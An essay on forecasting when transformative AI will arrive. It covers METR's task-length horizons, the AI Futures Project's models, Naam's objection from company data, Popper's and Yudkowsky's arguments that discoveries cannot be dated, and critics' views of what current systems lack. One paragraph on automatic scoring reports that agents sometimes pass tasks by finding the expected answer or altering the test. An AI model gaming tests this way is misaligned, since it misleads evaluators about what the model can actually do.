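The slowdown had not appeared by 20 November 2026, when METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports the update's main results: recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee,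 2026) lists GPT-5, released in August 2025, at three hours. Going from 3 hours to 40 in the 13 months between the two releases takes about 3.7 doublings, or one every three and a half months, which is close to METR's rate, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

METR also added open-ended tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

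The same account reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar was lower than usefulness. The ratings suggest improvement, but two verbal ratings a year apart can't establish a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. A trend forecaster can argue that judgment is also improving, from a lower starting point, but METR's results don't yet rule out the breakthrough view that existing methods lack judgment.

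### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually finishes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models usually failed. Most of the tasks behind the original chart took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Lee notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". The interval was too wide to show whether progress had sped up that winter.

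Adding longer tasks takes a lot of human work. Timing three people on each of 100 tasks that last a working week would take 12,000 hours, nearly five times the human effort behind the original study. A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* in March 2026 that the evaluation team might struggle to create tasks long enough for the models of late 2026. The team did produce longer tasks by November, but Newsroom America describes the human completion times for those tasks as estimates, which are less reliable than measured times.

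Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the horizons more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in those estimates and included the failed human attempts that METR's method leaves out. Counting these attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The reanalysis did not test for one possible bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the estimated times for those tasks would be too low, which could also change the doubling time.

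Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) fits new statistical models to METR's data and finds that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a small gain in ability can lengthen the horizon several times. Lee lists GPT-4 at 4 minutes in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 at 40 minutes in December 2024, so the weak link between length and difficulty may explain some of the growth between them.

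Automatic scoring can also distort the estimate, because an agent can sometimes pass without doing the work, for instance by finding the expected answer or altering the test. Counting such a run as a success makes the horizon too long, while counting it as a failure may make it too short, since the agent might have managed the task without cheating. The set has only a few dozen long tasks, so how evaluators count such runs on a handful of them can noticeably change the estimate for the best models.

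The choice of tasks can matter more than any of this. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. METR's figure of about a week for a broader set of tasks doesn't contradict this, because a model has a different horizon for each kind of work. A forecaster has to decide which kind matters.

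### From a horizon to a date

Turning a horizon into a date takes three numbers: the current horizon, the required horizon and the doubling time.

months to arrival = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and compares the recent doubling time with the one METR found in 2025.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
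|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 7.2 | 26 months | 51 months |

AI would finish tasks that take a person a working month by mid-2027 at the faster rate and early 2028 at the slower one. Both dates are earlier than the range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 that Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from their own trend. Tasks that take a working year would follow between the summer of 2028 and the spring of 2030. If the 40-hour figure is wrong by a factor of 2.3, each date moves by about four months at the faster rate. Requiring 80% reliability, which cuts the task length fivefold, delays each date by about eight months.

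*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how coding agents change the economics of software, extrapolates METR's data to the same horizons of a working month and a working year. It gets a range of dates by resampling the models 10,000 times, but cautions that this range reflects only variation among the models, not uncertainty about METR's tasks. The paper also stresses that a horizon isn't the time an agent can work unattended. An agent with a 40-hour horizon might finish a 40-hour task in one hour, or fail at it.

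### The AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses the length of tasks AI can finish to forecast when AI will reach a milestone on the way to transformative AI, which it calls the automated coder. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

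The group's model relates the horizon to effective compute rather than simply extending METR's line. Choosing the horizon an automated coder would need therefore also determines the effective compute it would need, which serves as *R* in the trend formula. The model then simulates the growth of effective compute, with feedback from automated research as in Davidson's model, to estimate when it reaches the required level.

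In the model, later doublings can take less time than earlier ones for two reasons. First, automated research speeds up further AI progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's uncertain estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as before. Second, the horizon may grow faster than exponentially even when effective compute grows at a steady rate. An AI that could do every software task people can, however long, would have no finite horizon. Steady doubling never produces an infinite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, growth must become faster than exponential at some point before it arrives. The argument doesn't establish when that happens, and anyone who thinks long projects need an undiscovered idea will reject its premise.

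The forecast depends heavily on the size of the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then reaches a working year after 16 months instead of 20. Any number of doublings would fit within 36 months, because the shrinking intervals add up to a finite total. On these assumptions, an unlimited horizon would arrive by late 2029. If the intervals shrink by 5% each time, the total is 72 months and the date moves to late 2032.

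The required horizon is a matter of judgment, since nobody has seen an automated coder. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, cut his estimate from three years to one in April 2026. Using the table's figures, this change makes the forecast date about six months earlier at the faster doubling time and eleven months earlier at the slower one. In the same update, his median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the group had switched to METR's newer measurements.

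By August the group was dissatisfied with horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It also wrote that people disagree strongly about how much the trend should steepen, and that this choice can lead to vastly different predictions. The group added two other ways of setting the threshold and gave the most weight to one based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

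The simplest version of that method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was already 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

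The starting figure for uplift is weakly supported. A METR study measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's employees gave 4. If uplift was 1.2 in August 2026, the same calculation puts the date 33 months later, in the spring of 2029. The five-month doubling time also relies on employees' impressions, so Kokotajlo chose a slower rate than the surveys implied.

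The other new method relates capabilities to the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The forecaster guesses how much that company would be earning when the automated coder arrives. Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him basically the same answer, and he became somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs before working out the results. But he supplied the uncertain inputs to all three calculations from the same general view of AI progress, and the group acknowledged that its members might have favoured values that confirmed what they already thought. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be.

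Kokotajlo's colleagues adjusted the model's dates by hand. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead thought these figures were too confident and reduced them to 60% and 80%. Eli Lifland moved his dates later to allow for errors in the model. He had done the same with the previous model, which gave December 2028 for a similar but somewhat stronger milestone. His own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

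The group also judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in its *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down.

### Naam's objection from company data

On the day METR published its November update, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that horizon charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He used data that OpenAI and Google had released about tasks their own staff gave to AI agents. The agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

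To compare these figures with the charts, Naam used a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index. The predicted horizons were about nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and about six hours, 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high. Naam acknowledged that exponential growth closes such gaps, since a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. His more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

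Part of the gap in level comes from timing different people. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while a company's researchers know their own code. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of METR's internal code changes, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. Dividing Naam's factor of 33 by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of roughly two to seven times, or three to ten months of progress at the recent rate. Naam knew of this difference and put it at up to tenfold, but replied that the gaps he found were much larger.

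Naam's claim that growth is slow is harder to answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to those two points for each month, with each task placed at the middle of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. This is a doubling time of about five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than the seven months of 2025. On the same fit, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks used in the fit. But it suggests that Naam's finding of slow growth depends on the success rate he chose, and that the fast growth the charts show at 50% partly holds in real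 work.

Which success rate matters depends on how easily people can check the result. An agent that succeeds half the time can try again if a test catches every failure, but someone has to inspect everything if mistakes stay hidden. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks finished can still need substantial correction. Success rates in OpenAI's data also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

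The record of tasks may also understate growth. If researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, the success rate at a given task length rises more slowly than ability does. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem. Naam's comparison covers only two companies because Anthropic has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and his data from Google cover a single period, so they give no growth rate.

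## Why some hold that the date of a discovery cannot be forecast

Forecasts based on compute or task length extend a measured trend. People who expect a discrete breakthrough reply that no measured trend shows when a discovery will happen. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the most general argument for this in the preface to his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*. In 2021, Yudkowsky made a narrower case against using computing power to predict when AGI will arrive.

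### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking *historicism*, his name for theories that claim to have found the laws of historical development and so to know what comes next. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his argument, which has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
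3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
4. No scientific theory of historical development can therefore serve as a basis for historical prediction.
5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore misconceived.

Few people would dispute the first step, so the argument depends on the second. Popper found the second step convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post gives the internet as an example. Anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of what it would be and how it would work would already have made the discovery, which would then have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this reasoning is not a logical proof, but he said he had a proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He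 published that proof only in 1982.

He also limited the argument, which rules out predictions of historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. Economists, for example, can still test a theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

Trend forecasters can claim this exemption. Mises Wire describes a similar defence of Marx, one of Popper's targets, according to which Marx pointed to tendencies and never made unconditional predictions. Cotra likewise estimated when enough compute would be affordable if business went on as usual. But algorithmic progress, one of the two growing quantities in the trend formula, consists of new knowledge. If Popper's second step is right, nobody can project it decades ahead.

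### Dating a discovery without knowing its content

Popper's reasoning shows that nobody can know the content of a discovery before making it. It doesn't show that nobody can predict the date, which doesn't obviously require knowing the content. A thief who tries every code on a four-digit lock, one every five seconds, can't know the right code until he hits on it, but he knows he will have it within 14 hours and has an even chance of having it within seven. Similarly, a computer can often display how long a calculation will take before it has the answer.

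People have also forecast when research would reach a given result. Moravec expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's computing power before 2010, and Yudkowsky, who rejects the rest of his forecast, says they did so in 2008. This took two decades of work on chips, and nobody had the results of that work in 1988. To make his forecast, Moravec needed only a record of steady progress and reasons to think it would continue.

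Yudkowsky accepts that people can foresee a discovery without knowing its content. He thinks AGI will come eventually, because researchers keep making progress and human brains show that the problem has a solution. He doesn't claim to know the design or who will build it, and he objects only to predicting when it will arrive.

The thief can say the longest the lock could take to open because he knows how many possible codes there are. If the lock might have anywhere from four to fourteen digits, trying every code could take him from 14 hours to about 16 million years, and knowing exactly how fast he works doesn't narrow that range. Yudkowsky thinks AI forecasters are in much the same position.

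### Three quantities, only one of them measured

Yudkowsky wrote his essay as a series of imaginary conversations, with Moravec in 1988, an anonymous forecaster in 2006 and Open Philanthropy in 2020. He tells them that the date of AGI depends on how much compute people have, how much they know, and how much compute they would need at any given level of knowledge. In symbols:

arrival = the first year *t* in which *C(t)* ≥ *N(K(t))*

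*C(t)* is the available compute, as before. *K(t)* is what people know in year *t* about cognition and algorithms, and *N* is the compute they would need to build AGI with that knowledge. Available compute rises steadily, and growing knowledge lowers the compute needed, so *C* should eventually reach *N*. Forecasting the date requires knowing how both change over time, but a forecaster can chart only *C*, because nobody has a good unit for knowledge or knows *N* for any level of knowledge, including today's.

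He illustrates this with a joke he calls "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which holds that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose the law is exactly true and the smartest people have an IQ of 190. The danger begins in 15 years if the minimum is now 200, but in 90 years if it is now 250. Even a perfectly reliable trend can't be used to predict a date when nobody knows the starting point. He argues that combining several estimates of the starting point wouldn't help if all of them were unfounded.

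Cotra's model includes all three quantities. Her threshold *R* is the value of *N* given the knowledge of 2020, and her rate of algorithmic progress is an estimate of how fast *N* falls. Yudkowsky objects that both numbers are guesses, and later events partly support him. Her largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, which belongs to the part he said nobody could graph. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues instead that the threshold, the compute AGI needs, is the hard part to estimate and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. That may be true, but nobody can check it until somebody trains such a system.

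Yudkowsky also applied the model to the past, taking Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress to mean that AI had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. On that reading, a team using the methods of 2006 could have matched any AI achievement of 2021 with about 50 times as much compute. He thinks this is plainly false, because researchers in 2006 had no good way to use the extra compute. Wider neural networks helped little and deeper ones didn't work. The 2007 winner of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the output of 107 separate models, where a team today might train one larger model.

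Cotra could reply that she treated breakthroughs separately from steady improvement, and that deep learning was a breakthrough. This answers the objection about 2006, but it also means that her rate of steady improvement can't be used to predict when the next breakthrough will come.

### Methods that use compute differently

Yudkowsky also objects to comparisons with biology because a new method uses resources in a new way. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI should arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because people know something about how brains and chips use energy. The same comparison sounds reasonable in FLOP because people know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation. If they knew more, he argues, they would find it just as useless.

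Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power use seriously if the evidence for it resembled the evidence for compute. That would be the case if, for instance, AI performance improved systematically as power use rose, and AI began to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition just as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He also thought researchers were more likely to match the brain's computational efficiency than its power efficiency.

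He is right that compute is a much better guide than watts. But most of his evidence comes from one family of methods, neural networks trained on large amounts of data. It is good evidence that more compute improves those methods, but much weaker evidence for any estimate of how much compute a future method will need.

### Whether compute can stand in for knowledge

In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman defended forecasts based mainly on compute. He wrote that progress in AI has come from more compute, more research labour and the passage of time. Compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few, and on plausible estimates hardware growth explains more of the progress. Compute also helps researchers make discoveries, because they can run more experiments and because cheap computing makes compute-hungry algorithms more attractive. If he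 is right, much of the growth in knowledge follows from growth in compute, which forecasters can track.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that labour is not the same as knowledge. A fixed number of researchers keeps adding to the stock of algorithms, so slow growth in labour doesn't show that algorithms contributed little. A forecaster still has to say when algorithms and compute together will reach the human level. Shulman agreed that if compute and labour had always grown together, nobody could separate their effects using that record alone. He pointed to other evidence, including experiments that run old and new software on old and new hardware, the effects of sudden changes in the supply of compute, and data from individual research papers. He said this evidence tends to indicate that hardware contributed more to the improvement than software did.

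Kosoy then asked whether chatbots in the style of ELIZA, a scripted program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu suggested that new methods mainly extend the range over which extra compute improves results. Where an old method still works, he thought, a new one does only slightly better. A forecaster could therefore state the requirement in FLOP as used by 2020 methods, and assume that one FLOP used by later methods equals a number of 2020 FLOP that grows smoothly each year.

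Kosoy doubted that compute and performance would relate in the same way across very different algorithms. She also asked what a requirement in 2020 FLOP means if the methods of 2020 level off. Matching a later method might then take an astronomical amount of real compute, or be impossible with any amount. Kokotajlo answered that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough. Kosoy replied that she had asked what the figure meant, not how large it was.

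Her objection makes a large difference to the forecast date. Suppose transformative AI needs a score of 100 on some scale of ability, and present methods gain 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute until they level off at 60. The next method might gain 20 points per tenfold increase, or only 5. If compute grows fourfold a year, the remaining 40 points would take a little over three years at the faster rate and about 13 at the slower one, plus any wait for the new method to appear.

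Shulman's evidence about the past doesn't settle which case is more likely. Jacob Cannell, a commenter who agreed with Shulman about hardware, thought the important algorithmic advances change how performance scales with compute, and saw that as the main uncertainty. Xu granted that an estimate of the requirement in 2020 FLOP might be as wrong as a 1950 estimate in watts would be. Smooth conversion between methods is a reasonable assumption while researchers are improving one family of methods, as they have been since 2020. It is least reliable when one family replaces another, which is the case the breakthrough account describes.

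### The record of past forecasts

Yudkowsky supports his argument with heavier-than-air flight and nuclear weapons, which some people had expected, but not in 1903 and 1945. He says that two years before each, people were still claiming it would take 50 years, while others had called it imminent decades too early. He doesn't name any of these people. He concludes that people should expect no more than two years' warning of AGI, and perhaps less if they aren't paying close attention. Even if he is right about both inventions, he chose two famous surprises, which show that forecasters can be badly wrong but not how often they are.

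He also cites "Platt's Law", a half-joking rule he credits to the author Charles Platt, which says that every AI forecast puts human-level AI thirty years after the forecast is made. Cotra's 2020 report, with a median of about 2050, fits it almost exactly.

Platt's own remark seems to have been milder. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, largely by extending the trend in hardware. He noted Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been "making claims like this for the last thirty years". This describes how long people had been making such claims, and doesn't say that they always put the event the same number of years away. To avoid a date that keeps receding, Vinge added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

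The data support a looser version of the rule. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found that both experts and non-experts most often predicted AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. The research group AI Impacts reports in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* that predictions from before and after 2000 are fairly similar, though public predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic. It adds that if earlier forecasters' methods failed, that is some evidence against today's methods.

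Karnofsky thought "a few decades" had been a good answer for the last few decades. Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2035. A forecaster who always answered "thirty years" would have named 2020 in 1990, 2030 in 2000, 2040 in 2010 and 2050 in 2020, and would never have been more than 15 years out. But the 2020 forecast would be no better than the 1990 one, despite thirty more years of evidence, which suggests the method added little. Karnofsky even found Moravec's prediction impressive, given that he himself expected transformative AI around 2060 and that most people thought it nowhere near. That praise relies on his own forecast being roughly right, which is part of what Yudkowsky disputes.

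Forecasts that keep putting a discovery the same number of years away aren't always mistaken. If a discovery is equally likely in every year until somebody makes it, the expected wait stays the same however long people have already waited. The pattern has also weakened recently. Astral Codex Ten puts the current range of AGI forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and notes that by 2022 Cotra had moved her own date to 2040, then 18 years away.

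### Why the argument points to earlier dates

Someone can think that discoveries can't be forecast and still expect AGI fairly early. Yudkowsky declined to name a year, but he expected AGI sooner than Cotra did and admitted that his behaviour seemed to imply a median date well before 2050.

In the essay, the Open Philanthropy character objects that if present methods might never produce AGI, Cotra's date isn't an upper bound, and Yudkowsky can't call it predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection is partly fair. He distinguishes his claim that the biological estimate gives very little information about the date from his claim that Cotra's dates are too late, which comes from his own view of how research works. He can hold both because he can reject her calculation and still have other evidence.

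His other evidence is that knowledge accumulates and researchers look for ways to reach their goals with less computation. He suggests that, with what people knew in 1960, the most efficient way to get AGI from an unlimited computer might have been to repeat evolution, which would take about 10⁴³ operations. Researchers now have *gradient descent*, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors, and this lowers the estimate by about ten orders of magnitude. Anyone who uses today's most efficient known method to estimate how much computation AGI will need in 2050 is ignoring everything people will learn in the meantime. He thought even a modest improvement within deep learning could overturn Cotra's calculation.

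Yudkowsky therefore expects AGI before 2050, either because existing methods will need less compute than Cotra thought or because a better method will replace them. Astral Codex Ten considers his reasoning basically right and says the first possibility is what happened. That judgment is early, since by the blog's own account nobody has built AGI yet, and someone who thinks AGI requires a breakthrough can still doubt that deep learning will lead to it.

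Yudkowsky also argues that being unsure of an early date is no reason to move it later, because general doubt about one's own judgement doesn't favour later dates over earlier ones. One of his characters claims that doubt should spread a forecast over more years, which pushes the median out. Yudkowsky answers with a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. It is spread far more widely, yet it implies about 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which even that character finds overconfident.

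His expectation still depends on a forecast about discoveries, which he says are hard to know in advance. He writes that three decades is enough time for some big changes of method in a field with so many researchers, though he names neither the method nor the year. This fits the weak claim that nobody can give the date, but not the stronger claim that nobody can give meaningful odds. Yudkowsky seems to accept this, since he says that anyone who plans for the future acts on implicit probabilities, but he expects those probabilities to be intuitive and not very good until AGI is close.

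Yudkowsky would trust a forecaster more if their model also made bold predictions about the next few years. His Open Philanthropy character reasonably replies that a forecaster who gives a wide range of dates need not make them. The AI Futures Project made such predictions in its *AI 2027* scenario, and by its own assessment, events have moved only somewhat more slowly than the scenario described. That near-term record is better than Yudkowsky's argument would suggest, though the group graded its own work and its most important prediction cannot yet be checked.

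## What today's systems are said to lack

Yudkowsky expected a better method to replace today's but did not say what it would add. Other critics each name something that current systems lack and argue that more compute won't supply it. Most are discussing large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text. Naming a gap makes the breakthrough account easier to check, because people can see whether the gap closes and what closes it.

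### Knowledge of the physical world

Yann LeCun, whose research on neural networks helped make current AI possible, thinks LLMs lack a model of how the physical world behaves. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build such "world models" at his own company, AMI. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, "LLMs will not lead to human intelligence"). His alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), builds an internal representation of its surroundings and predicts how that representation will change, whereas an LLM predicts words.

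To argue that more text won't help, LeCun compares a model with a child, using figures given in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* ("The 'godfather of AI' rejects the idea of AI as intelligent as humans"). A large model might train on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 3 bytes each, that is 60 terabytes, which would take a person over 100,000 years to read without a break at 250 words a minute. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in visual data at about 2 megabytes a second, or roughly 100 terabytes in all. The child has therefore received more data than the model, including things people rarely write down, such as how objects move when pushed.

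The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the child's 100 terabytes is repetition, because one moment of sight is nearly identical to the next. People blind from birth receive none of this data and still develop normal intelligence, though touch and movement may teach them the same things. The argument is also an objection to training on text rather than to scaling, since a company could train a larger model on video.

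Some researchers doubt that video would be enough. AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues in its chapter on AI with a physical body that an agent can't learn how to act by passively watching. The chapter finds no intrinsic obstacle to building agents with bodies and human-level ability, and suggests that researchers may already have some or most of the parts.

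LeCun's proposed remedy, JEPA, is a neural-network design he has already published. If it is the missing ingredient, the remaining task is to make it work at scale rather than to make an unforeseeable discovery. More compute would help with that.

### Learning from little experience

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles for testing AI, argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a high score at one skill is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. Training with more compute therefore adds skills without making the system quicker to learn the next one. LLMs did badly on his puzzles for years, then improved sharply once developers trained them to reason at length about each problem. Chollet called the improvement genuine,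 and wrote in December 2024 that no amount of extra compute for GPT-4 would have produced it and that further progress depended on new ideas.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, makes a related claim about generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new cases. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who becomes one of the best after 10,000 hours of practice and another who does very well after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He also suspects that companies choose training tasks that look like the tests on which they want good results, which would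 help explain why models do so well on hard tests and then make elementary mistakes at work.

One reply is that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for vision, hearing and movement, so he gives little weight to LeCun's point that people learn to drive in about ten hours. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people still learn them from far less experience than models need. He concludes that people have a better way of learning, and that machines could have it too. He allows that neurons might do more computation than researchers think, which could make the problem harder. In that case, Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain would also be too low.

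Sutskever separates poor generalisation from another problem that compute could solve. When a model learns a long task by reinforcement, it gets no feedback until it finishes, which is the difficulty behind Cotra's effective horizon. A *value function* estimates partway through whether an attempt is going well, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but says developers could get the same results more slowly without them. Such an improvement raises *A(t)* in the trend formula. But he doesn't believe that a hundred times more scale would transform what models can do.

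A hundredfold increase is only two orders of magnitude, though, and Cotra's central estimates lay several orders beyond the largest training runs of 2025. Sutskever could be right about the next hundredfold, and brute force could still work at a scale nobody can yet afford. His forecast is also compatible with the trend account. He expected present methods to "go some distance and then peter out", yet he gave 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person, a range that overlaps many compute-based forecasts. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing. This version is harder to refute, because steady progress no longer counts against it.

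### Symbols and brains

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with *symbolic* methods, which apply explicit rules to explicit facts. A network does well on cases that resemble its training examples, but in his view it does not reliably apply abstract rules to other cases. The rule for long multiplication, for example, works for numbers of any length, but a network that has only seen examples tends to fail as the numbers grow. A bigger network can handle longer numbers, but it still fails eventually.

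Companies have partly taken Marcus's advice. Models now write and run computer programs while they answer, and a program is a symbolic method. In a July 2025 newsletter, he argued that Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 had vindicated his approach by doing this. He has a point, but it fits poorly with the breakthrough account, because developers added symbolic methods with tools that had existed for decades, and the trend in ability continued through the change.

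Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks today's systems lack the human brain's learning algorithm. In his 2025 "Foom and Doom" posts, he argued that this algorithm is fairly simple, that nobody has worked it out, and that LLMs do not approximate it well enough to reach AGI. LLMs get most of their ability by imitating what people have written, whereas people invented language, farming and science with nobody to imitate. On this argument, more compute makes LLMs better at imitating people but does not make them able to invent.

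Byrnes comes closest to holding all three of these often conflated claims. He thinks that AGI needs a new concept, that its date can't be predicted from the progress of LLMs, and that ability will jump when it arrives, because he expects the algorithm to need much less compute than companies already have. In Yudkowsky's terms, *C* is already larger than *N* would be with the right knowledge, so compute trends would be almost no help in predicting when AGI arrives. The evidence is mostly the human brain, which shows that such an algorithm exists but not that machines need it. Reinforcement learning has also begun to take models beyond imitation, since it rewards whatever solves a problem, including methods no person wrote down.

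### Forming ideas instead of copying them

The broadest claim is that today's systems cannot form ideas of their own. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with the AI researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen distinguishes copying an idea from getting it "originarily", by working it out. The idea need not be new to the world. He says children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is, then attach the word to the concept they already have. He thinks LLMs don't learn this way, and that people who ask whether AGI is near are asking about this ability.

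He doesn't expect compute to supply it because he thinks a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search, with rich feedback on how well each brain learned over a lifetime. Human researchers have few of them so far. As evidence, he says current systems do poorly on truly novel tasks, need far more data than people, and achieve much less than a person with the same knowledge would.

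Benson-Tilsen also describes how trend forecasters see AI systems succeeding at more and more kinds of task, and so expect current research to produce success at truly creative tasks soon, even though systems may still do much worse at those. He asks what justifies this induction, since a trend across tasks that resemble the training data need not continue into tasks that don't. This is a fair challenge to anyone who extends METR's trend line, which comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers. It doesn't show that the trend will end, and he argues only that AGI is not extremely likely within ten years.

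### What AI researchers said in 2025

People often cite the survey in the AAAI panel's March 2025 report as proof that the field agrees with such critics. In the survey, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The panel invited the association's community to take part and received 475 responses. Of the respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, about 20% were students, and 53% were in North America.

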